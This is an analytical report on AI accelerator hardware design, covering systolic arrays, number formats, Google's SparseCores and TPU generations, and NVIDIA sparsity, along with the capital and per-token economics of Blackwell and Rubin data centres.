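Specialised cores let a chip do much more arithmetic with the same silicon and power. Matrix units save energy by sharing each instruction and each memory read among many multiplications. Narrower number formats let similar silicon do several times as many operations, which raised NVIDIA's peak rate about ninefold from V100 to Rubin. Small units can help just as much with particular work. Google's SparseCores take about 5% of a TPU's area and power, but one recommendation model ran five to seven times faster with them than with part of its data in the host's memory. The growth in 16-bit FLOPS, however, has come mostly from more transistors.

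### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

An ordinary processor uses almost none of its energy on arithmetic. Dally (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* that one instruction on an ARM processor takes about 250 pJ, while the 16-bit addition it performs takes 0.03 pJ. The processor uses the rest to fetch and decode the instruction, find its inputs and keep track of other instructions.

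A GPU instruction has less overhead, about 30 pJ in Dally's figures for an old 45 nm process. This overhead matters less when each instruction starts a larger calculation.

| One instruction performs | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
| Four FP16 multiplications and their sum | 6 pJ | 83% |
| An FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 21% |
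| An 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 16% |

NVIDIA's first tensor cores multiplied 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-adds. The whole instruction uses 140 pJ, or 2.2 pJ per multiply-add instead of 31.5 pJ, a 14-fold saving.

A systolic array also saves energy on memory. For example, a 2 × 2 array might hold the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. Two pairs of activations, (5, 6) and (7, 8), arrive from the left. The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one clock tick later. Activations move right and running sums move down.

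| Clock tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The bottom row outputs 23 and 34 for the first pair, and 31 and 46 for the second. The array does eight multiplications but reads only four weights and four activations, because it uses each one twice. Without reuse, it would need 16 reads.

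Dally puts a 32-bit read from a small SRAM at 5 pJ. If every multiplication had to read two 16-bit numbers, then read and write a 32-bit running sum, memory would add about 15 pJ to the 1.5 pJ of arithmetic. A 256 × 256 array uses each activation in 256 multiplications. It spreads the energy of memory access over hundreds of multiplications, so memory adds less than 0.1 pJ to each one in a large batch. Passing numbers between neighbouring cells also takes energy, but the wires are very short.

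The cells in the example are idle half of the time because the array has to fill and empty. A 256 × 256 array would be busy 89% of the time when processing 4,096 rows of activations, but only 11% of the time with 64 rows, unless the next multiplication started before the last one finished.

### Larger arrays

Jouppi and colleagues list two 128 × 128 arrays for TPU v2 in 2017 and four 256 × 256 BF16 arrays for Ironwood in 2025, an eightfold increase in multipliers. Ironwood's peak rate suggests that it has eight such arrays, not four. Doubling the sides of a square array quadruples its multipliers but only doubles the number of values that must enter at its edges, so each multiplication needs half as much data from outside.

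Larger arrays waste more space on matrices that don't fit evenly. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-wide array and fills 59% of the columns on average. A 128-wide array needs three passes but fills 78%.

Large arrays are also more vulnerable to manufacturing defects. Patel, Xie and Nishball estimate in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) that NVIDIA's arrays grew from 32 × 32 in Hopper to 64 × 64 in Blackwell, still much smaller than Google's. They point out that NVIDIA can switch off a small defective unit, whereas a TPU has only a few large ones. Google has since added a spare row to Ironwood's arrays, which adds about 0.4% more cells to a 256-row array.

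### Narrower numbers

Narrower numbers need much smaller multipliers. A multiplier combines every bit of one fraction with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The table counts significant bits, including the leading 1 that floating-point formats don't store. The areas and energies are Dally's figures for a 45 nm process.

| Format | Significant bits | Bit pairs to combine | Multiplier area | Energy per multiplication |
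|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 | n/a | n/a |
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 7,700 µm² | 3.7 pJ |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 1,640 µm² | 1.1 pJ |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | n/a | n/a |
| FP8 (common version) | 4 | 16 | n/a | n/a |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | n/a | n/a |

The FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times the size of the FP16 one, almost exactly the ratio of the bit pairs they multiply. Yet Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that halving the numbers' width usually only doubles a chip's FLOPS. The wires and registers that deliver the numbers shrink only in proportion to the numbers' width, and the running sums stay wide. TPUs multiply in BF16 but add in FP32, and at 45 nm an FP32 adder takes 4,184 µm², more than twice the area of an FP16 multiplier.

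The speedup from a narrower number format also depends on whether the designers build faster arithmetic for it. TPU v5p has the same peak rate in 8-bit floating point as in BF16, so switching from BF16 to 8-bit saves memory without speeding up the arithmetic. Rubin's dense FP4 rate is almost nine times its 16-bit rate, because NVIDIA widened the tensor cores only for the narrower formats.

Four bits are too few to represent a whole matrix well. The Next Platform, a technology news site, quotes Dally as saying that a simple switch from FP8 to FP4 would make accuracy "drop precipitously". FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so if the largest weight in a matrix is 6, a weight of 0.1 rounds to zero.

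Shared scale factors for small groups of numbers, as in NVFP4, reduce this problem. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, a scale factor of 0.02 turns 0.1 into 5. That rounds to 4 or 6, which becomes 0.08 or 0.12 when scaled back. Dally reports that this scaling took only 0.8% more energy on a research chip with 4-bit integers. The chip did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly ten times as many as Hopper. But it covered just 0.153 mm², ran at 0.46 V and processed inputs that were half zeros, so the number format explains only part of the difference.

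Faster matrix arithmetic can also make other units the bottleneck. The attention step of a language model includes softmax, a function that computes an exponential for each score and runs outside the tensor cores. Patel and colleagues report that on Hopper in FP8, the matrix multiplications and the softmax each take about 1,536 clock cycles. If one ran after the other, doubling the speed of the tensor cores would cut the total from 3,072 cycles to 2,304. Making the exponential unit 2.5 times as fast instead, as NVIDIA did in Blackwell Ultra, would cut the total to about 2,150. Programmers try to run the two steps at the same time, but the overlap is never perfect. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google rebalanced the vector units in TPU 8t for much the same reason.

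### SparseCore and embedding lookups

Recommendation models choose which adverts, videos or search results to show. Many of their inputs are categories, such as the words in a search query, and an embedding table turns each category into a row of numbers. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table with 80,000 words and 100 numbers for each. For a three-word query, the chip looks up three rows and typically adds them.

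At four bytes per number, that is 1,200 bytes read for 200 additions, or one operation for every six bytes. Ironwood's matrix units need about 316 operations per byte to stay busy. The rows are also at unrelated addresses, and often on different chips because a model's tables can total several terabytes. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes Google advertising models that each have hundreds of tables, with between 64 and 300 million rows per table.

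Google built the SparseCore for these lookups. Each SparseCore has 16 tiles, and each tile has its own channel to HBM and can have several reads in progress at once. A fetch unit reads rows into the tile's share of a 2.5 MiB memory, and a vector unit processes them eight numbers at a time. During training, a flush unit writes the updated rows back to HBM. Five more units handle other embedding operations across all 16 tiles. The system also removes duplicates, so it doesn't fetch the same row a thousand times when a thousand queries in a batch contain the same word.

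A TPU v4 has four SparseCores, with 512 vector lanes in total, alongside matrix units with 131,072 multipliers. The SparseCores use about 5% of the die area and 5% of the power. That is at most 30 mm² of a die under 600 mm², and about 9 W of the 170 W that Google measured on average for the chip and its memory.

In the 2023 paper, Jouppi and colleagues tested a Google recommendation model on 128 TPU v4 chips. Performance fell by a factor of five to seven when they moved the embedding tables from the TPUs to CPU memory. Part of that drop comes from server memory being slower than HBM, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the SparseCores. A fairer test would have kept the tables in HBM and used the TPU's ordinary vector units. The paper argues that those units would handle small, scattered reads poorly, but doesn't measure how poorly.

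The SparseCore's value also depends on the workload. In October 2022, recommendation models and similar networks took up 24% of Google's training on TPU v4. If those models had run five to seven times slower, Google would have needed about 2.0–2.4 times as many TPUs in total. A customer who trained only language models would have gained little from the SparseCore.

The tables also have to fit in HBM. Kurian and colleagues explain that Google first trains its advertising models on 64–256 chips, then keeps them up to date with only one to four. Four TPU v4 chips have 128 GiB of HBM, which may be too little for the tables. If so, the tables have to go on ordinary servers, which can slow training considerably.

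### From lookups to collective operations

Google's workload moved away from the task it had designed the SparseCore for. Jouppi and colleagues (2026) report that Transformers, the networks behind language models, now make up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs. Google therefore also uses SparseCores to run collective operations, in which many chips exchange and combine data. In an all-reduce, for example, four chips that hold the partial results 1, 2, 3 and 4 all end up with the total, 10.

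Collective operations, like embedding lookups, need little arithmetic but a lot of data movement. A SparseCore can run them while the matrix units do other work. SparseCores also find the largest values in a list and handle some small operations during decode. Google made SparseCores more general-purpose with each generation, and their performance rose 2.4-fold from v5p to Ironwood.

The eighth generation uses two designs. TPU 8t keeps the SparseCore for embeddings and collective operations. TPU 8i, the serving chip, replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with one Collectives Acceleration Engine, which only combines and synchronises results. Google put it on the I/O die, next to the network links. ServeTheHome reports that data for these operations no longer has to travel to the compute die or through HBM.

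Google says the engine cuts the on-chip delay of a collective operation by a factor of five. In decode, a model with 80 layers split across many chips needs about 160 of these operations per token. If each took one microsecond, half of it on the chip, the engine would save 0.4 microseconds per operation and 64 microseconds per token. For 64 TPU 8i chips that each take 210 microseconds to read their share of the model and its cache, that would cut the time per token from 370 to 306 microseconds, or about 17%. The chips also use a new network layout, which reduces the longest path between two of them from 16 steps to seven.

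### Structured sparsity

Since the A100 in 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero. To allow this, the weights must follow a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores only the other two weights and their positions. For example, if the weights are 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0, and the activations are 2, 5, 3 and 1, the tensor core selects the first and third activations and calculates 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6.

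Doing two multiplications instead of four lets the chip process twice as many weights in the same time, which is why H100's advertised FP16 rate, 1,979 TFLOPS, is twice its dense rate.

Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so developers have to set half of them to zero and usually retrain the model to recover its accuracy. Patel and colleagues write that "no one uses" the feature. This analyst's remark has no data behind it and is probably an exaggeration, but it suggests that most models gain nothing from the feature.

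Even a model with the right pattern would run less than twice as fast, because attention multiplies activations by other activations, which don't have the pattern. If multiplications by weights took 80% of the time, halving that time would make the whole model 1.67 times as fast. In decode, the benefit would come mainly from reading less data from memory. Two 16-bit weights and their two-bit positions take 36 bits, instead of 64 for the four original weights, so the chip could read the weights about 1.8 times as fast.

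### Removing units and splitting chips

Designers can also specialise a chip by removing hardware. FP64 is important for scientific simulations, but AI models hardly use it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP64 performance in NVIDIA's top GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA removed many of the FP64 units in Blackwell Ultra to make room for extra FP4 and FP6 units, which left scientific users worse off. AMD's top GPU of 2025 has 63 times Blackwell Ultra's FP64 rate.

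Google's separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and serving (TPU 8i) differ mainly in their balance of compute and memory. TPU 8t can do about 1,930 FP4 operations per byte read from HBM, and TPU 8i about 1,170. TPU 8t has 17 GB of HBM per PFLOPS of FP4, and TPU 8i has 29 GB. A single design for both jobs would leave more dark silicon in one of them. Each chip can still do either job, which is useful because part of each training step is much like inference.

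Prefill and decode could also run on different chips. NVIDIA already combines Rubin GPUs with Groq's SRAM-based chips, which take over part of the decode work. Alternatively, software can divide identical GPUs between the two phases. Patel and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Dynamo, which can move GPUs from one phase to the other as demand changes. For example, an AI research assistant that reads many documents and writes a short answer needs mostly prefill.

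That flexibility can be worth as much as specialisation. Suppose a site has 60 prefill chips and 40 decode chips, each 30% faster at its own job than a general chip. If demand shifts so that general chips would spend 80% of their time on prefill, the 60 prefill chips limit the site to 97.5% of the work that 100 general chips could do (60 × 1.3/80), and most of its decode capacity is idle.

### Format, area or process?

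From V100 to Rubin, NVIDIA's dense peak rate rose 280-fold, from 0.125 PFLOPS in FP16 to 35 PFLOPS in FP4. That gain can be roughly broken down using published figures.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Narrower format, from 16 bits to 4 | 8.8× |
| Larger compute-die area | 2.0× |
| More transistors per mm² | 8.2× |
| More 16-bit FLOPS per transistor | 2.0× |

A 280-fold rise in FLOPS is about eight doublings. Four came from more transistors, three from the number format, and one from faster clocks and better use of each transistor. Maximum power rose 7.7-fold at Rubin's higher setting, so FLOPS per watt grew much less than FLOPS.

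NVIDIA itself estimates that the manufacturing process contributed much less to performance gains. Dally's 2023 talk covers the thousandfold rise in inference performance from the K20X GPU of 2012 to the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to Blackwell.

| Source of the gain | Dally, to H100 | Dally, to Blackwell | The Next Platform, to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
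| Number format | 16× | 32× | 4× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | Part of architecture |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | Part of architecture |
| Architecture as a whole | n/a | n/a | 100× |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× | 2.5× |
| Die size | n/a | 2× | n/a |
| Total | 1,000× | About 5,000× | 1,000× |

The Next Platform credits the move from 32 bits to 8 with a fourfold gain because the numbers are four times narrower. Dally's factor of 16 probably reflects the much smaller multipliers. Both totals include the doubling from sparsity, so the gains without it are half as large.

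Dally's factor of three for process is hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in transistor density from V100 to Rubin alone. He seems to count only faster or more efficient transistors as process gains, and to credit the extra transistors to the formats and instructions that use them. The two sources of improvement are hard to separate. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, by Dally, Turakhia and Han, attributes most of the speed-up in such chips to the parallelism that specialisation allows, but the parallel units need extra transistors.

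Dally claims that efficiency rose 1,250-fold up to Blackwell, which implies that the rest of the 5,000-fold increase in performance came from a fourfold rise in power.

### The Accelerator Wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), argue that the gains from specialisation soon run out for any one task, because there are only so many good ways to arrange a calculation on a fixed number of transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model the performance that a chip's size, process, clock speed and power limit should allow. They divided each chip's actual gain by the gain the model predicted, and call the result the chip specialisation return. It is the part of the gain that comes from better design and software.

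| Task | Gain in performance | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips | 510× per mm² | 1.7× |
| Video decoding on dedicated chips | Up to 64× | No gain for the best chips |
| Game graphics on GPUs | Up to 16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | About 9× and 24× for two models | Up to 6× |

Moving Bitcoin mining from an ordinary processor to the first dedicated chips raised performance per square millimetre about 1,000-fold. Later chips improved mostly because they had more and better transistors.

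Neural networks were the exception, because returns from specialisation in deep learning were still improving, Fuchs and Wentzlaff write in a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today. They expect in their paper that these returns will level off as the field matures. Their neural-network data come only from reprogrammable chips running two image-recognition models, so the data provide little evidence about GPUs or TPUs with large matrix units.

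Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs have "hurdled the Accelerator Wall", because peak performance per pod grew 3,600-fold over five generations. But this figure doesn't test the argument. A factor of 36 comes from putting more chips in a pod, and a factor of two from switching from BF16 to FP8. The remaining 50-fold gain in BF16 FLOPS per chip includes the benefit of more transistors, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff would divide out. Jouppi and colleagues also say that TPUs grew mainly in scale and number of components, and they credit denser logic for the larger matrix units.

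A rough estimate suggests that peak BF16 FLOPS per transistor barely changed from TPU v3 to Ironwood. TPU v3 had 10 billion transistors. Google hasn't published a count for Ironwood, but at Blackwell's density, two dies with a total area of 1,200–1,700 mm² would hold about 156–221 billion, or 16–22 times as many. Peak BF16 FLOPS rose 19-fold.

Google's best evidence is an earlier comparison, in which TPU v4 did 2.7 times as much work per watt as TPU v3 on Google's own applications. The 2023 paper attributes about 40% of this gain to the newer process and the rest to design, such as switching off the clock in idle circuits. If the two contributions multiply, the process gave a factor of 1.5 and design a factor of 1.8, so design still contributed more in Google's third generation of training chips. However, the paper doesn't show how the split was calculated, and some of the design improvements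 can be made only once.

Chips made on similar processes can also differ a lot in how much work they do per watt. TPU v4 and NVIDIA's A100 are both 7 nm chips from 2020, with 22 billion and 54 billion transistors. In Google's comparison, TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast on BERT, a language model, while A100 drew 1.93 times as much power. On ResNet, an image model, the factors were 1.67 and 1.33. TPU v4 therefore did about 2.2 times as much work per watt on both models. This result is approximate because the speeds come from systems with about 4,000 chips and the power figures from systems with 64. It is also a difference between two designs from the same year, whereas Fuchs and Wentzlaff study how much each new generation adds.

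Narrower number formats are the strongest evidence against an early limit to the gains from specialisation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff class them as a form of specialisation, and NVIDIA has gained three of its eight doublings since V100, which already had tensor cores, from them. But a four-bit format can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

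## Does more content per watt make computing cheaper?

More content per watt makes computing cheaper only if it raises performance per watt by a larger percentage than it raises cost per watt. From Blackwell to Rubin, the capital cost per watt of a data centre rose by about 17%, while peak FP8 and FP4 performance per watt roughly doubled. Each dollar of capital therefore buys about 1.8 times as much peak FP8 and FP4 performance, but about 18% less BF16 performance. Buying the hardware accounts for most of a site's yearly cost, while electricity accounts for only about 5–12%.

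### Compute per dollar

The relationship follows from dividing one ratio by another:

compute per dollar = compute per watt ÷ capital cost per watt

Suppose an old system delivers 1 TFLOPS per watt and costs $30 per watt, and a new one delivers 2 TFLOPS per watt and costs $45 per watt. The new system delivers twice as much compute per watt at 1.5 times the cost, so it delivers a third more per dollar. If it cost $60 per watt, it would deliver the same compute per dollar as the old one.

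Any definition of power works as long as both ratios use the same one, because the watts cancel. Dividing FLOPS per watt of chip power by dollars per watt of site power would give a meaningless answer.

How much cheaper computing becomes depends on the kind of content added per watt. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for NVIDIA's top GPUs, launch price per watt of TDP rose by about 13% a year and FP16 FLOPS per watt by 55%. FLOPS per dollar therefore grew by about 38% a year (1.554/1.13). Memory bandwidth per watt grew by only 19% a year, so bandwidth per dollar grew by about 6%. As a result, hardware for decode has become cheaper much more slowly than the FLOPS figures suggest.

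### What a gigawatt costs

The industry usually quotes capital cost in billions of dollars per gigawatt, which is the same number as dollars per watt. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (November 2025), Jensen Huang estimated that NVIDIA receives $20–25 billion of each gigawatt's cost for Hopper and about $30 billion for Blackwell, with Rubin "probably higher".

Nine months later, on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), NVIDIA put its revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin. It did not explain why it had lowered the Hopper and Blackwell figures. The change makes the growth look steeper, because revenue per gigawatt now rises by 60% from Blackwell to Rubin, whereas it would rise by a third with the earlier Blackwell figure.

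The $40 billion is also closer to a maximum than an average. It covers processors, several kinds of network and Groq's SRAM-based chips, but Huang expected the vast majority of data centres to use Rubin racks alone. At these rates, the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue that NVIDIA (2026) reported for the quarter to October would correspond to about 3–4 gigawatts.

| Estimate | What it covers | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
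|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, November 2025 | NVIDIA's revenue | $20–25 billion | about $30 billion | higher |
| NVIDIA, August 2026 | NVIDIA's revenue | $18 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| NVIDIA, August 2026 | Whole data centre | n/a | n/a | $60 billion |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | Whole data centre | n/a | $35 billion | n/a |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Whole data centre | n/a | $40.5 billion | $47.3 billion |

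*Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba) attributes another widely quoted figure, $47 billion per gigawatt, to Young Liu, the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn. The figure probably comes from Bernstein, an investment research firm. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜) describes a Bernstein report of 8 June 2026 with the same 3,557 racks per gigawatt, $9.1 million per rack and $1.3 billion yearly power bill. In both accounts, depreciation is about six times the power bill. Neither article connects Liu with Bernstein, but two separate estimates would be unlikely to agree on the exact number of racks.

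Bernstein's method also shows that the figure covers a whole data centre, not just NVIDIA's share. A Rubin rack is rated at 220 kW, and Bernstein assumes that racks use about 78% of a site's power, so a one-gigawatt site can power roughly 3,557 racks. The racks cost $9.1 million each, or $32.3 billion in total. Land, buildings, and electrical and cooling equipment add about $15 billion.

NVIDIA's $60 billion per gigawatt may reflect the same prices as Bernstein's $47.3 billion, but count only the power of the racks. On that basis, Bernstein's total becomes $47.3 billion ÷ 0.78, or $60.6 billion, and the racks alone cost $41 billion, close to NVIDIA's $40 billion. The match doesn't prove this, because Bernstein's rack price includes storage and other parts that NVIDIA doesn't necessarily sell.

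### From Blackwell to Rubin

Comparing compute per dollar also requires the number of Blackwell racks per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com summary of Bernstein's earlier research, puts the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack, including the rack's share of the building, which implies about 5,900 racks per gigawatt. Both generations have 72 GPUs per rack, so a gigawatt runs about 427,000 Blackwell GPUs or 40% fewer Rubin GPUs, about 256,000.

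Each Rubin must therefore do at least 1.67 times as much work as a Blackwell for the site's total to rise. The table multiplies the gain per GPU by 0.6 to get the gain per gigawatt, then divides that by 1.17 to account for the 17% rise in Bernstein's figure for capital cost.

| Rubin relative to Blackwell | Per GPU | Per gigawatt of site power | Per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense FP4 or FP8 FLOPS | 3.5× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
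| HBM bandwidth | 2.4–2.75× | 1.4–1.6× | 1.2–1.4× |
| Peak dense BF16 FLOPS | 1.6× | 0.96× | 0.82× |
| HBM capacity | 1.5× | 0.90× | 0.77× |

Arithmetic becomes much cheaper for customers who can move to FP8 or FP4, but about a fifth more expensive for those who stay with BF16. Memory capacity per dollar fell by almost a quarter.

卜 reports Bernstein's compute figures as 720 PFLOPS of FP8 per rack for Blackwell and 2,520 for Rubin. That is 10 and 35 PFLOPS per GPU, which are the dense FP4 rates, not the FP8 rates. The dense FP8 rates are half as high for both chips, so Rubin's rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's in either format.

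The costs are less certain. Bernstein's estimate for Blackwell rose from $35 billion in November 2025 to about $40.5 billion in June 2026. Compared with the older figure, Rubin's capital cost per watt is 35% higher, and the FP8 gain per dollar falls to 1.6 times. If cost per watt rose by the 60% that NVIDIA gives for its own revenue, the gain would be only 1.3 times.

Some of the increase also comes from storage rather than the accelerators. Bernstein includes about $1.28 million of storage in each Rubin rack, compared with $20,000 per rack in its 2025 estimate. At 3,557 racks per gigawatt, the Rubin storage costs $4.6 billion. Flash memory prices rose 11-fold from their low in April 2023 to May 2026, and the two estimates probably assume different kinds of storage. Capital cost per watt rose even though the accelerators' logic area and HBM capacity per watt both fell from Blackwell Ultra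 to Rubin.

### Cost per token

Peak rates don't show what a customer pays for useful output. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, a SemiAnalysis report by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), compares the cost of generating tokens. It estimates the full cost of owning and running one GPU for an hour at $3.57 for Rubin, $2.36 for Blackwell Ultra (GB300) and $1.84 for the first Blackwell (GB200).

Rubin thus costs 1.94 times as much per hour as the first Blackwell. By Bernstein's rack counts, it uses 1.67 times as much site power, so its hourly cost per watt is about 16% higher. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein made their estimates separately and agree closely on this step.

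The performance data come from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production Rubin rack on DeepSeek R1, an older open model. The prompts were 8,000 tokens long and the answers 1,000. SemiAnalysis had not verified the results. The first two columns of gains use Blackwell's software as of July 2026, and the last two use the first Blackwell's software from 2025.

| Speed for each user | Tokens per MW, against GB300 in 2026 | Tokens per dollar, against GB200 in 2026 | Tokens per MW, against GB200 in 2025 | Tokens per dollar, against GB200 in 2025 |
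|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 tokens/s | about 2× | about 1.5× | under 3× at low speeds | just over 2× at low speeds |
| 150 tokens/s | n/a | n/a | about 10× | almost 8× |
| 200 tokens/s | about 4× | 3× | about 6× | about 5× |

By the same identity, a tenfold gain per megawatt and an eightfold gain per dollar at 150 tokens per second imply that cost per watt rose by about 25%. At 200 tokens per second, the implied rise is 20%.

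The 2026 columns are the relevant ones for most buyers, who would run today's software on either machine. Even in those columns, the gain depends on the speed they want to sell. Ibarra and colleagues report a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt at 300 tokens per second, but GB300 can barely reach that speed, which inflates the ratio. Their summary gives the first Blackwell as the baseline for this figure, but their own data show that it cannot reach that speed.

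NVIDIA's claims are larger and fit poorly with its revenue figures. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that NVIDIA promised about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, at about a tenth of the cost per token. If both hold for the same work, cost per watt has not changed. In August the company claimed 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra and a 35-fold lower cost per token, which would mean cost per watt fell by 14%. On the same call, NVIDIA put its revenue per gigawatt 60% higher than for Blackwell. The throughput and cost claims may come from different workloads or speeds, but if customers pay more for each watt, their cost per token can't fall by a larger factor than throughput per watt rises.

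### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

Capital cost per watt leaves out how long the equipment lasts and what it costs to run. A fuller version is

yearly cost = *r*₁ × *K*₁ + *r*₂ × *K*₂ + electricity + other running costs

where *K*₁ is the price of the servers and network, *K*₂ is the price of the building with its power and cooling equipment, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are capital recovery factors. A capital recovery factor is the share of the purchase price that the equipment must earn each year to repay the money with interest by the end of its life. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for facilities, which last longer.

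The next table applies these factors to Bernstein's Rubin site. The higher electricity figure, from Bernstein, assumes full power all year at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour (1 million kW × 8,760 hours × $0.15). The lower figure uses Epoch AI's price of $0.0834 per kilowatt-hour and its average load of 71%.

| Item | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Racks ($32.3 billion) | $7.8 billion | 70–76% |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling ($15 billion) | $2.0 billion | 18–19% |
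| Electricity | $0.5–1.3 billion | 5–12% |
| Total, without staff, maintenance and taxes | $10.2–11.0 billion | 100% |

In Epoch AI's model, a Blackwell site costs $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of computing equipment. The model's inputs imply that electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that, or 7%.

The lifetime of the servers affects the yearly cost far more than the price of electricity does. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The $6 billion difference is about ten times the electricity bill. An operator who replaces working chips early to get more efficient ones could lose more on the old hardware than it saves on power.

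Performance per watt still matters to buyers because power is scarce, even though it is cheap. A 1-gigawatt site built with Rubin instead of Blackwell has 2.1 times the peak FP8 rate and costs about $7 billion more. Getting the same increase by adding Blackwells would take another 1.1 gigawatts and about $45 billion. A company that can't get the extra power will accept a higher capital cost per watt, so NVIDIA can charge more.

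### Google's claims for TPU 8t and TPU 8i

The identity also gives a rough estimate of how Google's cost per watt has changed. Google claims that TPU 8t, its newest training chip, has up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar and up to twice its performance per watt. If both maximums apply to the same work, cost per watt fell by 26% (2/2.7 = 0.74). For TPU 8i, the serving chip, Google claims 1.8 times the performance per dollar and twice the performance per watt, and the same calculation gives an 11% rise in cost per watt.

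The directions make sense, because TPU 8i has much more HBM and SRAM than Ironwood, while TPU 8t has fewer HBM stacks.

The 2.7 is also the ratio of TPU 8t's peak FP4 rate to Ironwood's peak FP8 rate (12.6/4.6 PFLOPS). The claim may therefore mean only that the two chips cost about the same and the customer switches to a narrower format. Someone who trains in FP8 or BF16 would then save much less. TPU 8i's peak rate is 2.2 times Ironwood's, so by the same reasoning, a gain of 1.8 times per dollar implies that TPU 8i costs about 22% more than Ironwood.

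"Per dollar" could also refer to rental prices, which Google sets. Google can improve the per-dollar figure without changing the hardware, by accepting a lower profit on the new chips or charging more for the old ones.

### Price and manufacturing cost

The price of an accelerator is a poor guide to the cost of the silicon inside it. Epoch AI uses a price of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, with a range of $17,000–22,000. If a wafer holds 65 large dies and 82% of them are usable, as in the earlier example with spare units, each good die costs about $375. Rubin's two compute dies would then cost about $750, while Bernstein estimates that NVIDIA sells the GPU for about $55,000, excluding memory.

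HBM costs much more than the compute dies. According to 卜, Bernstein put HBM4 at $16.6 per gigabyte in June 2026 and expected about $53 by 2027. At those prices, the cost of Rubin's 288 GB would rise from about $4,800 to $15,300, or from 6 to 20 times the cost of the dies. That increase would add about $2.7 billion across a gigawatt of Rubins.

Component costs for the whole industry show the same imbalance. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the parts in each AI chip designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, multiplied it by the number of chips made each quarter and added up the results. It based the logic cost on wafer prices, dies per wafer and yield, and the HBM cost on capacity and price per gigabyte. Both include an allowance for parts lost during packaging.

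| Share of component spending | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Advanced packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts, such as substrates and power delivery | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Each range in brackets comes from varying the cost of one component while holding the others at their middle estimates. If memory's cost is at one extreme and all the other costs are at the opposite extreme, memory's share of the cost could be anywhere from 42–62% in early 2024 and 54–73% in late 2025. The share probably rose, since an error in the assumed prices would tend to shift both periods' estimates in the same direction, but the data don't prove it because these wider ranges overlap.

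Total spending on these parts grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for two thirds of the increase. The estimates end before Rubin and the memory price rises of 2026, so HBM's share is probably higher now.

Google has said that memory makes up more than 75% of the cost of a server's parts. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 63%, which excludes the ordinary DRAM used by the server's host processors. Memory is a much smaller share of the price the customer pays.

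| Memory counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Parts of AI chips, late 2025 (Epoch AI) | 63% |
| All memory | Parts of a server (Google) | Over 75% |
| HBM | Price of a Rubin rack (Bernstein) | 12% |
| All memory and storage | Price of a Rubin rack (Bernstein) | 35% |

### Who gains from more silicon per watt?

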